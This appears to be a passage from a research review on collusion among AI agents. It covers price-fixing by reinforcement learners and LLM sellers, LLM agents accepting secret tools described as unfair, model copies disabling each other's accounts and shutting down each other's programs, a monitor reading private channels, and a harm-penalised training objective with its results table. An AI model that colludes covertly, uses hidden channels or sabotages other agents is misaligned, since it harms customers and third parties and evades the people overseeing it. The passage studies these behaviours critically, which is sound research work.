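Collusion may not show up in the team's score. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage while the team's regret stayed near its normal level. Reading the messages helped more. When a monitor read the private channel and reported any coordination to the whole team, the advantage of GPT-5.4-mini coalitions fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

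### Collusion when each player has its own reward

Individual reward can produce collusion for the same reason it favours cooperation with a tit-for-tat player. A face-cream seller who undercuts a shared price of 185 dollars earns 66,120 dollars in that round. If a price war then leaves both sellers with nothing, the seller would have earned as much from two rounds at the shared price, and more with every further round.

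Learning algorithms that are not language models can also raise prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research in which independent reinforcement learners did so given only their own past payoffs. It also describes a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Researchers disagree about why prices rise. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites evidence that simple learners punish price cuts, and other work that attributes high prices to how the algorithms learn. Deep reinforcement-learning agents have settled closer to competitive prices.

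Language models can also collude over prices without training on the game. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny.

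Anthropic counts both matching prices and agreements as collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence. Sellers with equal costs can end up at the same price by competing, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were. High prices alone do not prove coordination either. In a pilot by Cahyono, GPT-6-Luna sellers with no history together started above the price a monopolist would choose.

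*Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026), an article on the Norwegian news site Digi.no, covered Anthropic's work under a headline about price-fixing and sabotage. The sabotage came from a different experiment than the price-fixing. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and at first they did not know about each other. They disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly shut down each other's programs. The agents were in conflict because their instructions were incompatible, and they were not colluding. The outcome varied by model, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

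Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept tools for colluding. Agents playing for their own scores could accept a private channel or secret hints, both described to them as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the tools when they were described as unfair, but often accepted them when the description was neutral.

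These rates partly reflect a general tendency to accept tools, because the same ten models accepted fair tools, open to everyone, 95–100% of the time. Without the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, while the eight open-weight models' rates did not change.

Optimising agents for profit can strengthen collusion even if their weights stay the same. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), repeatedly revising the agents' prompts to increase profit made prices steadier and brought profits closer to the monopoly level.

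### Subtracting harm from the reward

If both joint and individual reward can favour collusion, a trainer may have to include the harm in the reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose the objective

$$J=u-\lambda_e e-\lambda_c c-\lambda_x x$$

Here $u$ is the player's own payoff, and $e$ measures hostile opponents' gains at its expense. The term $c$ measures harmful coordination with a partner willing to collude, and $x$ measures losses outside the players' own payoffs. The $\lambda$ weights differ between games. In a repeated auction, for example, the collusive partner always bids low, and $x$ measures how inefficiently the auction allocates the items.

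Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO) trains models with GRPO on this objective, after supervised fine-tuning on the play of hand-written strategies. Arumugam and colleagues tested it on versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 with about 4 billion parameters. Their safety score is the value of $J$, so higher is better:

| Game and model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After SEPO |
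|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, Gemma | −2.05 | −1.05 | −0.90 |
| Auction, Qwen | −2.86 | −1.78 | −1.20 |
| Negotiation, Gemma | −0.32 | −2.77 | +2.19 |
| Negotiation, Qwen | −4.98 | −3.20 | −0.74 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | −13.11 | −7.89 | −1.85 |

In the auction, the closest of these games to price-fixing, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Gemma's inefficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.21 at that stage and did not change under SEPO. In the negotiation results, each model played a different version of the game. When the versions were swapped, both models scored lower on safety after SEPO than before any training.

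The results do not show that SEPO reduces collusion. Arumugam and colleagues report no separate collusion rate. They also do not compare SEPO with GRPO trained on the player's payoff alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the gains.

The collusion penalty may not have affected training, because Arumugam and colleagues describe it as shared across the group. They point out that GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels any penalty the whole group shares, and say they avoid this problem for exploitation by measuring it separately for each sampled game.

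An equal penalty on both messages in a DPO pair would also cancel, so the trainer needs to measure the harm in each message's own rollouts and subtract it before ranking the messages. In the face-cream market, subtracting more than two-thirds of the customers' loss from the sellers' joint payoff would rank the competitive message above the proposal to charge 185 dollars.

Penalties for harm can also discourage useful cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty reduced the rate of harm in risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors a favour caused may let agents keep helping while choosing safer ways to do so.
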